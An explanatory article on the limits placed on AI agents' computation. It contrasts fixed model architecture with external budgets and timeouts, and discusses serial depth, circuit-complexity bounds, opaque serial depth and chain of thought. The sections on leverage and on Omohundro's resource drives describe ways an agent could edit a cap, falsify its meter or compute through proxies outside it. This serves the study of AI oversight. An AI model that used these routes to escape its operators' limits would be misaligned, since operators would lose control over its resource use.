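# Architectural compute limits and externally enforced caps on AI agents

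## Two kinds of limit on an agent's computation

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal that a person has given it. Agents write software, search the web and run experiments. Two kinds of limit apply to how much computing an agent can do. Some limits follow from how the model works. For example, a model with 48 layers puts each piece of text through those 48 layers and cannot add another. Other limits are enforced by something outside the model that tracks the agent's use and stops it at a set amount, as a phone company cuts off a customer's data when the monthly allowance runs out.

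People who run agents use outside limits to control costs and to keep agents from doing more than intended. How far they can rely on such a limit depends on what the agent can do to change or get around it, and the phrase "compute limit" leaves out most of the details that determine this.

### A short run

Suppose a company asks an agent to find every invoice that it paid twice last year. Software splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model. The model is a stack of layers, each of which does a large amount of arithmetic on the output of the layer below. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes.

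The model can only produce tokens, so it cannot open the company's accounts itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format requesting that outside software be run, in this case a short script that sorts the invoices by supplier and amount. The program around the model, called the harness, detects the request, runs the script and adds the result to the text for the next forward pass. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly describes the harness as the software that lets a model work as an agent by handling inputs, coordinating tool calls and returning their results. The request, the model's own writing and the script's output must all fit in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at one time (200,000 tokens, say).

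The harness repeats this loop until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit. Suppose the company limits each reply to 4,000 tokens, each script to sixty seconds, and each run to two dollars.

### What would have to change

The 48 layers and the two-dollar budget both limit the agent's computation. They differ in what would have to change for the agent to exceed them.

An architectural limit is a bound that follows from the structure of a model's computation and needs no counting or enforcement. For example, a token in a 48-layer model passes through only 48 layers because the model has no more, and no separate process counts the layers or stops the token. Adding a 49th layer would change the computation itself, requiring an extra block of arithmetic and, in practice, more training to make use of it.

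The run could cost three dollars without any change to the model if someone raised the spending limit or if the process that checks spending against it failed. The limit is an environmental cap, which means that something outside the model counts use and stops or refuses any more. The meter counts use, and the scheduler grants, withholds or ends it. A cap is only as reliable as these two components, so it matters a great deal whether the agent can access the meter.

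Operating systems were capping programs long before AI agents existed, allotting each one some memory and processor time and killing any that went over. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that such limits don't depend on what the program is trying to accomplish. He argues that agents need budgets they can reason about, so that an agent might spend more on a valuable goal or simplify its approach when money runs short. He also thinks enforcement should come earlier, since the agent may already have run up a large bill or done something irreversible by the time a meter stops it. His argument seems right, but a budget that exists only in the agent's reasoning is not a cap, because an agent told to spend at most two dollars can still spend more if no meter enforces the limit.

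Some limits fall between the two kinds. The company set the maximum reply length to 4,000 tokens when it started the model, and it could have chosen 8,000 without changing the model. In a looped transformer, which sends its state through the same layers several times before emitting a token, the operator likewise chooses the number of loops. During a run, that number determines the depth of the computation, just as the layer count does, and no separate process has to check for extra loops. Exceeding a run-time setting like these requires changing the number but not the model, so it is important to find out who can change it.

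The term "context window" covers two limits, and the test gives a different result for each. The first is the length of text the model can make sense of, which depends on its design and training. The second is the length at which a provider's server rejects a request, which may be a number in a configuration file, set lower than what the model could handle.

### Total computation and serial depth

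"Computation" can also mean either of two quantities. Total computation is the number of steps. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Checking 3,000 invoices against a list of suppliers takes a lot of total computation but has little serial depth, because 3,000 clerks could each check one invoice at the same time. Following a trail of 3,000 files, each giving the location of the next, has high serial depth, so extra clerks would not speed it up.

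When a 48-layer model reads 10,000 tokens in one forward pass, it does at least 10,000 times the work of reading one token, but no chain of dependent steps is longer than 48 layers. When the model writes 300 tokens, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the longest chain can pass through the stack 300 times, or 14,400 layers. Much of the interest in depth concerns how long a chain of computation a model can run without writing anything that people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) set out to measure this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

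Caps differ in the same way. A ten-minute timeout limits depth, because steps that wait for one another take time, but the total can still be very large if the agent can start a thousand machines at once. A quota of 100 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that run most of these models) limits the total. It limits depth only trivially, since a chain can't have more steps than the whole computation. The agent could use the quota on a hundred chips for an hour or on one chip for a hundred hours, and the single chip would get through a chain about a hundred times as long. Someone worried about long hidden reasoning therefore needs a different limit from someone worried about the electricity bill.

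### Leverage

An agent has leverage over a limit if its own actions can change the limit, cause its compute use to be miscounted, or get work done where the limit doesn't apply. People have been able to do all three on their own computers for decades.

An office worker with administrator rights runs out of mailbox space and changes the limit by raising her own quota. Someone else has a thirty-day trial of a drawing program, and on the twenty-ninth day he sets the computer's clock back a month. If the program relies on that clock, the trial continues, because the limit is still thirty days but the count is wrong. A student uses up her hours on the university's computing cluster and runs the rest of the job on a friend's workstation. She can finish the job because her quota never covered that machine, even though the quota is unchanged and the cluster's records are accurate.

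Each way around a limit needs its own defence. Restricting who may edit the number would have stopped the office worker but would not have prevented tampering with the clock. A tamper-proof clock would not have stopped the student. To do that, the university would have had to know about every machine she could use. Working outside the limit is also the hardest to object to, because it is often legitimate. The invoice agent does it when it hands the sorting to a script, which is the intended use of the script runner.

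An agent can't get past the 48-layer limit by editing a number or falsifying a count. If it needs a deeper computation than one forward pass allows, it has to spread the work over many passes, get the work done elsewhere, or have someone build a different model. The layer count is therefore very hard to tamper with but fairly easy to get around for an agent that can run scripts. An external cap may well be easier to tamper with and harder to get around. If a two-dollar budget covers every tool the agent can call, the agent can't avoid the budget by switching tools, so whether the cap holds depends on who can edit it and whether spending is counted accurately.

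### Where the agent ends

These judgements all depend on what counts as "the agent". Foster's definition excludes a bare language model, because such a model keeps no memory between interactions and pursues no goal across them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act, and the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Most engineers now use "agent" this way, which is awkward because the harness enforces many of the limits and is also part of the agent they are supposed to limit.

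An older answer comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A robot's motors are therefore outside the agent. So is the calculation of its reward, even when that happens inside the robot's body and the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task. Sutton and Barto also allow the boundary to be drawn in different places for different purposes, and they set an exercise on whether a driver's actions are the twitches of her muscles, the movements of the pedals, the turning force on the tyres, or the choice of where to drive.

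Applied strictly, Sutton and Barto's rule also places the layer count in the environment, because a model cannot give itself another layer. The rule therefore cannot replace the question of what would have to change, but it is useful for identifying sham limits. If an agent can freely rewrite the file that contains its timeout, the agent controls the timeout, so under the rule the timeout is part of the agent.

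There are three natural places to draw the line between the invoice agent and its environment. If the agent is only the model's weights (the learned numbers that its layers compute with), then its architectural limit is 48 layers per token, and the harness, the script runner and the budget are all part of the environment. If the agent is the model together with its harness, a rule in the harness that ends every run after fifty turns starts to look like part of the agent's own structure, even though a programmer could change it in a minute. If the agent includes everything it can call, then the script runner's processor is part of the agent, and the agent's serial depth is limited only by time, money and permissions, not by the layer count.

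Engineering choices also move the line between the two kinds of limit. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes how a tool for running code lets the model, rather than the harness, decide which tool results enter its context. The harness would otherwise pass every result back to the model as tokens, but with this tool the model can write a program that makes several calls, filters the results and returns only the final output. Anthropic presents this as a performance gain. A good deal of work can then happen without adding tokens to the context window, so a token count alone would not measure it.

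### Earlier versions of these ideas

By the mid-1980s, AI researchers were discussing the idea that a definition of good behaviour should include the machine's limits. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) made this idea precise. It criticised the ideal of perfect rationality, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, because working out which action that is takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, they remark, but may take 10^50 times too long.

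Russell and Subramanian addressed this by making the machine part of the problem. A machine M runs an agent program l one time step at a time and executes only a finite number of instructions in each step. Feasible(M) is the set of behaviours that programs can produce on M, and it is much smaller than the set that a computer could produce given unlimited time. V(l, M, E) is the value that program l achieves on M in a set of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that maximises V(l, M, E) among all the programs M can run. It may play worse chess than a perfect player, but no other program on M would do better on average in E.

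Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline as part of the task, specifically the utility function that scores the results, so actions taken after the deadline add nothing. They treat the machine's speed as part of the architecture. This comes close to the division between architectural limits and environmental caps. The best program depends on both the speed and the deadline. One of their examples includes a procedure that takes five seconds and gives a result worth 0.5, and another that takes seven seconds and gives a result worth 0.7. If the deadline is known to be at ten seconds, the slower procedure is better. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slower procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. Under their formula, it is then worth 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the faster one.

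In this framework, the utility function lies outside both the agent and its environment, so nothing the agent does can postpone a deadline. In practice, a deadline is usually a number stored on a computer, so an agent might be able to change it.

The best-known argument that agents would try to shift such limits comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources. In a 2008 talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and that more space, time, energy and matter make success more likely for almost any goal. The system will therefore tend to acquire them, even if its goal is only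 to win at chess. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), explicitly discusses computation. He argued there that a chess robot would improve its search algorithms because a one-time effort would benefit it for the rest of its working life.

Omohundro also discussed attempts to stop a system from modifying itself in the talk. He expected the system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. It might get work done outside what the restriction covers by building a proxy agent to run the computations it could not run itself, or by adding an interpreted layer that it could alter while its own source code stayed the same.

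*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a hostile reply to Omohundro, rejects the premise and takes him to be describing AI of the kind that already existed. The scepticism is surely justified for an ordinary chess program. Such a program chooses among legal moves, and renting a server is not a legal move, so nothing in its search could ever favour doing so. But an agent with a command line can start processes and contact other machines, so Omohundro's argument applies to it. Whether a given agent has the tendency is an empirical question, and training may have counteracted it.

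Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses four ways to restrict what an AI system can do, which John Danaher summarized for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world, for instance by allowing it only a text terminal. Stunting weakens the system itself, with slow hardware, less memory or a narrow range of data. (The other two are incentives, and tripwires that shut a project down when they detect something suspicious.) Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because a system stunted too little may overcome the handicap, while too much stunting leaves the designers with just another piece of dumb software.

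Stunting can use either kind of limit, or slow hardware, which fits neither. A designer can reduce memory by building a smaller machine or by setting a quota on a large one, but only the quota gives an agent a number to edit or a count to falsify. Slow hardware is not a limit in the model, since the same weights would run faster on a better chip, and no meter enforces it. It restricts speed, and it limits total computation only when there is also a deadline, a combination that Russell and Subramanian analysed. Bostrom's dilemma is also more severe for an agent that can call other machines, because the slow machine is then only one of the places where it can compute.

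## The fixed computation of one forward pass

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one. The invoice agent uses the same layers to write the word "the" as to write the total that the company overpaid. Within one pass, the model cannot do extra computation for the total.

### Operations per token

Most of a model's parameters, or weights, are in large grids of numbers. A layer multiplies each weight in a grid by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, counts this as two operations per weight. A model with N parameters therefore does about 2N operations per token.

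A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 represents each token between layers as a list of 8,192 numbers. With the usual proportions, each layer has about 12 × 8,192² weights, or 805 million, and the whole model has about 48 billion. It does roughly 97 billion operations per token. A 300-token reply therefore takes about 29 trillion operations, plus those needed to process the prompt.

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token. Their layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks which ones process the token. Mixtral-8×7B uses two of its eight experts at a time, and so a quarter of the weights in those blocks, according to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025). For such models the rule is two operations per active parameter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a test design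 with 91.32 billion parameters, of which 11.42 billion are active, so a token takes about 23 billion operations instead of 183 billion. The number of operations is the same whichever experts the router picks.

The amount is only approximately fixed because attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens, compares the current token with each earlier one and so needs more computation as the text grows. The 2N rule leaves out these comparisons because they use no weights. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) gives the extra operations per token as about 2 × layers × context length × attention width. This is small for ordinary requests. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, reported an average prompt of about 5,400 tokens and an average reply of 600 in late 2025, figures that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026)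 uses in its estimates. At 6,000 tokens, attention adds about 6 billion operations per token to the 97 billion in the example. At 131,072 tokens it adds about 129 billion, which more than doubles the average computation per token. Many newer models slow this growth by restricting some layers to part of the text.

The computation per token depends on the length of the text, which an agent can influence, and hardly at all on how difficult the next token is to predict.

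### Circuits of constant depth

The operation count measures total computation. Researchers use circuit complexity to describe the limit on serial depth. This field of computer science studies how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem. A circuit is a network of simple gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits.

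A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. For example, a single gate can determine whether more than half of the votes in a list are "yes", even if the list has a million votes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. They assume that each number inside the model uses a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. This is about as many bits as it takes to identify a position in the text, such as 17 bits for 131,072 positions.

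The proof builds a circuit for each layer in turn. An operation on numbers this short has relatively few possible inputs, so a circuit can store the entire operation as a lookup table, which takes three levels of gates. Approximate addition takes a constant number of levels, k, however many numbers are added. To imitate attention, the circuit compares every pair of tokens at once (three levels), adds up the scores (k levels), weights the tokens by their scores (three levels) and adds again (k levels). The rest of the layer's work takes three levels, for a total of 9 + 2k per layer. With three levels for reading the input, a model with L layers needs 3 + (9 + 2k)L levels, regardless of the length of the text.

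In practice, hardware stores each number in 16 or 32 bits no matter how long the text is. Taken literally, this fixed precision makes the model weaker. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that constant-depth transformers with constant precision cannot go beyond AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but cannot count without limit. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that analyses of transformers typically assume logarithmic precision anyway. At real lengths the choice makes little difference, since 16 bits can number 65,536 positions.

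### Which problems are out of reach

Membership in TC0 is an upper bound on what a transformer can compute in one pass. Proving that a transformer cannot solve a problem in one pass also requires proving that the problem lies outside TC0, and nobody has done that for most interesting problems.

Merrill and Sabharwal therefore attach a conjecture to almost every item on their list. Solving a system of linear equations exactly is out of reach if TC0 differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The same assumption rules out deciding whether any given grammar can produce any given sentence. Satisfiability (whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true) is out of reach if TC0 differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computing the permanent, a quantity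 that resembles the determinant of a matrix but is much harder to compute, is out of reach if TC0 differs from the counting class #P. These assumptions are very likely true, but they are unproven. Theorists haven't even proved that circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of n can do more than TC0 circuits, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as a fundamental open problem.

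*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without relying on conjectures, that a transformer with L layers cannot apply a certain sequence of L functions one after another if it is too small for its input. The proof applies when the number of attention heads, times their dimension, times the number of bits per value, is at most n raised to the power 1/2^(4L), where n is the input length in tokens. For one layer and 131,072 tokens, that product would have to be at most about 2. Every model in use is far larger, so the theorem matters for its method and doesn't limit any actual agent.

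The TC0 result has a similar gap between theory and practice because it is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n grows without bound. At any single length, a circuit could in principle hold a table of all the right answers, so the theorem does not determine whether a 60-layer model can solve five or fifty equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers may solve such problems easily when n is small. The theorem also concerns exact answers to every instance, so a model that gets 99% of cases right does not contradict it. It also does not apply once a model takes its own earlier output as input, as the invoice agent does after every token.

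The limit in the theorem comes from parallelism. Transformers process all the tokens of a text at the same time, which lets companies train them on thousands of chips at once, but a computation that splits up so easily cannot contain long chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to progress in AI. It argues that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time, requires more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation is not enough. The paper gives the example of Sudoku, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently in an easy puzzle, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others.

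They define a problem as parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of log n, where n is the input length. This class, TC, allows much deeper circuits than TC0, which requires constant depth. They call all other problems "inherently serial". Like Merrill and Sabharwal, they have to assume that TC is smaller than P, since otherwise every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time would be parallel.

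Their evidence includes another group's experiment on simulated robots, in which a network with eight layers of width 256 controlled a humanoid figure better than one with four layers of width 4,096. The deeper network had far fewer weights, so its better performance is hard to explain if only total size matters.

The hypothesis is less convincing for everyday questions. Liu and colleagues treat grade-school mathematics as inherently serial because the steps of a solution form a graph of dependent calculations, and evaluating such graphs is one of the hardest problems in P to parallelize. But this result applies to graphs of unlimited size. A school exercise might have six steps, and a 60-layer model may well have enough layers to compute them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case, and that a parallel method may solve most practical instances or get close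 enough to the right answer.

### Opaque serial depth

A model with 60 layers and one with 6,000 are both in TC0, because both numbers are constants. Comparing actual models therefore requires a numerical measure of depth. The number of layers is an imprecise measure because designers disagree about what a layer is, and some layers contain longer chains of arithmetic than others.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a neural network's depth by counting steps in a circuit. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The network's depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Only circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's number of parameters qualify. Without this restriction, every network would count as shallow,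 because a circuit could look up the answers in a huge table.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive opaque serial depth from depth by marking some points in the computation as interpretable, meaning that people can read and understand the model's output there. For each interpretable point, they take the depth of the function that computes it from the interpretable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. In an ordinary transformer every token counts as interpretable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass at the longest text the model accepts. They admit that "interpretable" has no precise definition, so whoever does the calculation has to decide which points qualify.

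They work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The four units work side by side, so the layer adds 2 to the depth.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds up the four products and applies a ReLU (1 step). The addition takes 2 steps, because the circuit adds two pairs and then adds the two results. The layer adds 4.
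- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which adds 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Real models follow the same pattern with longer lists. Adding 8,192 numbers in pairs takes only 13 steps because each step halves the number of values left, so the depth added by width grows with the logarithm of the width.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large model is impractical, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models.

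| Model | Layers | Width | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and contribute 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and contribute 151 + 2 log₂ T steps each, where T is the number of tokens. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, that is 181 steps each. Reading the input token and choosing the output token add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, not a step of reasoning, and most of the steps go into adding up long lists of numbers and rescaling the results.

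Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically. It takes seconds, but its results are around 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways of shortening the circuit. It gave a bound of 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts design with 11.42 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the mixture-of-experts design had 28 layers and a 512-token text, while Gemma had 48 layers and its maximum text length, and their widths also differed. The conclusion may still be true, since experts sit side by side and add weights without adding layers.

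### A second way to count

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published its own version on its blog in September 2026 and later expanded it into a paper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) keeps the general idea and changes two of the rules.

The first change is to count a point in the computation as readable if the model originally produced human-understandable material there, nobody has since added new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. Ordinary further training doesn't affect the result, even if the text turns into gibberish. This is deliberate, because it lets a developer work out a model's depth before training it. The drawback is that a model whose written reasoning has become unreadable can still get a low score.

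The second change concerns the gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. Each logarithm comes from adding up a long list. Three of the lists in a layer have d entries. A fourth has 4d entries, because the middle part of each layer is usually four times as wide, and its logarithm is 2 more than that of d. One list has an entry for each of the S tokens, and another has about 128 entries, which takes 7 steps. The remaining operations take about 8 steps, and 2 + 7 + 8 gives the 17.

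In the model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, where 13 is the base-2 logarithm of the width and 17 is that of 131,072 tokens. The 60 layers together take 5,160 steps. Doubling the width would quadruple the number of weights, and with it the 97 billion operations per token, but would add only 240 steps to the depth. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

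This model has almost the same number of layers as Gemma 3 27B, but its calculated depth is less than half of Gemma 3 27B's 11,662. Most of that gap comes from the two groups' different counting rules. For Gemma 3 1B at the same text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues calculated 1,954.

Under the looser rule, one gate can multiply two numbers by their weights, add the products and apply a ReLU, which takes three steps under the stricter rule. Gemma's numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and the first round of an addition can handle four numbers at once. Sheffield and colleagues also let much of the normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, run in parallel with other work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count four normalizations in sequence in every layer, and these account for 68 of the 169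 steps in a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but on different quantities. For models whose design is secret, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, with the same rules applied to both.

### Slow growth

By Redwood's measure, the depth of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) has grown slowly, and none that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is only about twice as deep. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI, and the most efficient number of parameters grows with the square root of that computing power. If both trends hold, Sheffield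 and colleagues estimate that depth will increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Two models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalization procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which alone adds 12,200 steps. Each run takes only 16 numbers as input and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore regard the high score as a flaw in their measure. They find the extra depth of Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning, because the model uses a form of attention that passes information along the text in a longer chain.

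Developers of closed models mostly don't publish these figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is only partly reassuring, because at the growth rate of open models, depth doubles in three or four years.

### What an agent or its trainers can change

An agent can do very little to increase the depth of a single pass. It can lengthen its context, for instance by opening large files, which adds steps under Redwood's formula. Going from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens adds seven steps per layer, or 420 in the 60-layer example, but the model uses them to add up longer lists of attention scores, so they are of little use for anything else. Filler text doesn't get around the limit either. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* proves that a constant-depth transformer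 stays within TC0 even with very large amounts of blank padding and extra width. The padding gives the model more space to store intermediate values but does not lengthen the chain of sequential steps. To get a longer chain, the agent has to write a token and begin another pass.

Training has more influence because it can teach a model to fit more of a task into the depth it has, though it cannot add depth to a fixed architecture. Suppose that the trail of 3,000 files from the earlier example fits in a model's context. For all the files at once, the model could work out which file lies two links ahead, then use those answers to find the file four links ahead, then eight, and so on. This is better than following the trail one link at a time, because twelve rounds cover 4,096 links. A model that used to follow the trail in writing might learn this method and do the whole task in one pass. If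 theorists are right that TC is smaller than P, some problems have no shortcut of this kind, and training could at best teach the model to handle small or typical cases of them.

Sheffield and colleagues discuss a 2024 method by Deng, Choi and Shieber that trains a model to carry out several steps of its written reasoning within a single forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues' measure of depth does not change after this training, even though the model does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. They therefore want developers to report both depth and the results of direct tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

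## Chain of thought and the limit on tokens

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result in the next forward pass and continue from there. This lets a model with a fixed number of layers carry out very long computations, but each step takes at least one token, so the number of tokens limits how long the computation can be.

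### From the top layer back to the bottom

Suppose a model starts with 5, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 989, and repeats. The results are 25, 625, 959, 900, 9, 81, 627 and so on. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a shortcut for large divisors whose factors are unknown. If one squaring takes six layers of a 60-layer model, one pass can do at most ten squarings, and no later layer can use the tenth result because it comes out of layer 60.

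Attention doesn't help here, because a layer can read from earlier tokens only what the layers below it computed there. A result from a higher layer can reach the lower layers only through the output. The model writes its tenth result as a token, the software appends the token to the text, and the next pass takes it in at layer 1 and does ten more squarings. A thousand squarings take 100 passes through the model's 60 layers, so the longest chain of computation runs through 6,000 layers.

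Little information fits through this route. In a model with a width of 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, the top layer's output for one token holds 131,072 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. That is enough for a number below 989, but a longer intermediate result needs several tokens and therefore several passes.

### What the extra steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each machine step. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time.

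Each token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. To work out the next step, the model needs the symbol in the current cell. It adds up all the recorded moves to locate that cell, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

The lookup is difficult because attention computes averages rather than sums. If the machine is at cell 6, attention gives 6/10 after ten tokens and 6/20 after twenty, so the same cell produces different values. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, the layer-norm hash, puts a count x seen at position i into the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescales the list to length 1, which cancels the i. The dot product of two such lists is exactly 1 if the counts match and less if they differ. For cells 6 and 7 it is 0.9997, so the model needs fairly precise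 arithmetic, and the proof assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the text length.

What a model can solve depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | What the model can solve | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | No general solution of linear equations, if TC0 differs from P |
| About log n | At most L, the problems that need memory proportional to log n | Still no test of whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links, under a standard conjecture |
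| About n | All regular languages, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check | Nothing that needs much more than n² time or more than about n memory |
| A power of n | Exactly P | Nothing outside P |

For a text of 131,072 tokens, log n is 17. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any concrete reasoning problem that log n steps would help solve. The results for longer chains assume a slightly modified transformer, in which attention is all-or-nothing and each layer can pick out part of its input before rescaling it.

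Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result for circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They assume that the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits and that its width grows with the logarithm of the text length. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained small transformers on tasks believed to be serial, including repeated squaring and combining a long list of permutations. Without a chain of thought, the models needed many layers or failed altogether, whereas with one they succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

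More steps keep adding power, at least from n steps upward. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable step count r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems are solvable with about r(n)^(1+ε) written steps but not with about r(n). Earlier work implied this only for a much larger gap. A Turing machine can solve in t³ time any problem a transformer can solve in t written steps, and a transformer can solve in t⁹ written steps any problem a Turing machine can solve in t⁹ time. Turing machines provably gain power between t³ and t⁹, so transformers must gain power between t and t⁹. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues assume that two nearby step counts have equal power. They then pad the inputs with blank symbols to extend this equality to larger and larger counts, until it contradicts the result for the larger gap.

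All these theorems concern what some set of weights could do. Training may not find those weights, and a trained model makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without an error. In practice, a model may therefore fail because of an error before it reaches its token limit.

### Which number runs out

The longest chain grows with the number of tokens the model writes, which can often be changed without building a new model. The context window, the output maximum and the thinking budget may each limit that number.

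The context window can be an architectural limit. In the model that Li and colleagues define, the model has learned one list of numbers for each position up to a maximum input length. It has no list for the next position, so it cannot take in another token, and no separate program has to count tokens to enforce the limit. If the invoice agent reads 100,000 tokens of records into a window of 131,072, it has 31,072 left for its reasoning and answer. Many newer models calculate positions with a formula, so they don't fail at a particular token, but they tend to become unreliable well beyond the lengths they were trained on.

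Enlarging the context window usually means training a new model. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) cites the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3, when Meta raised the window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens and doubled the width of its largest model.

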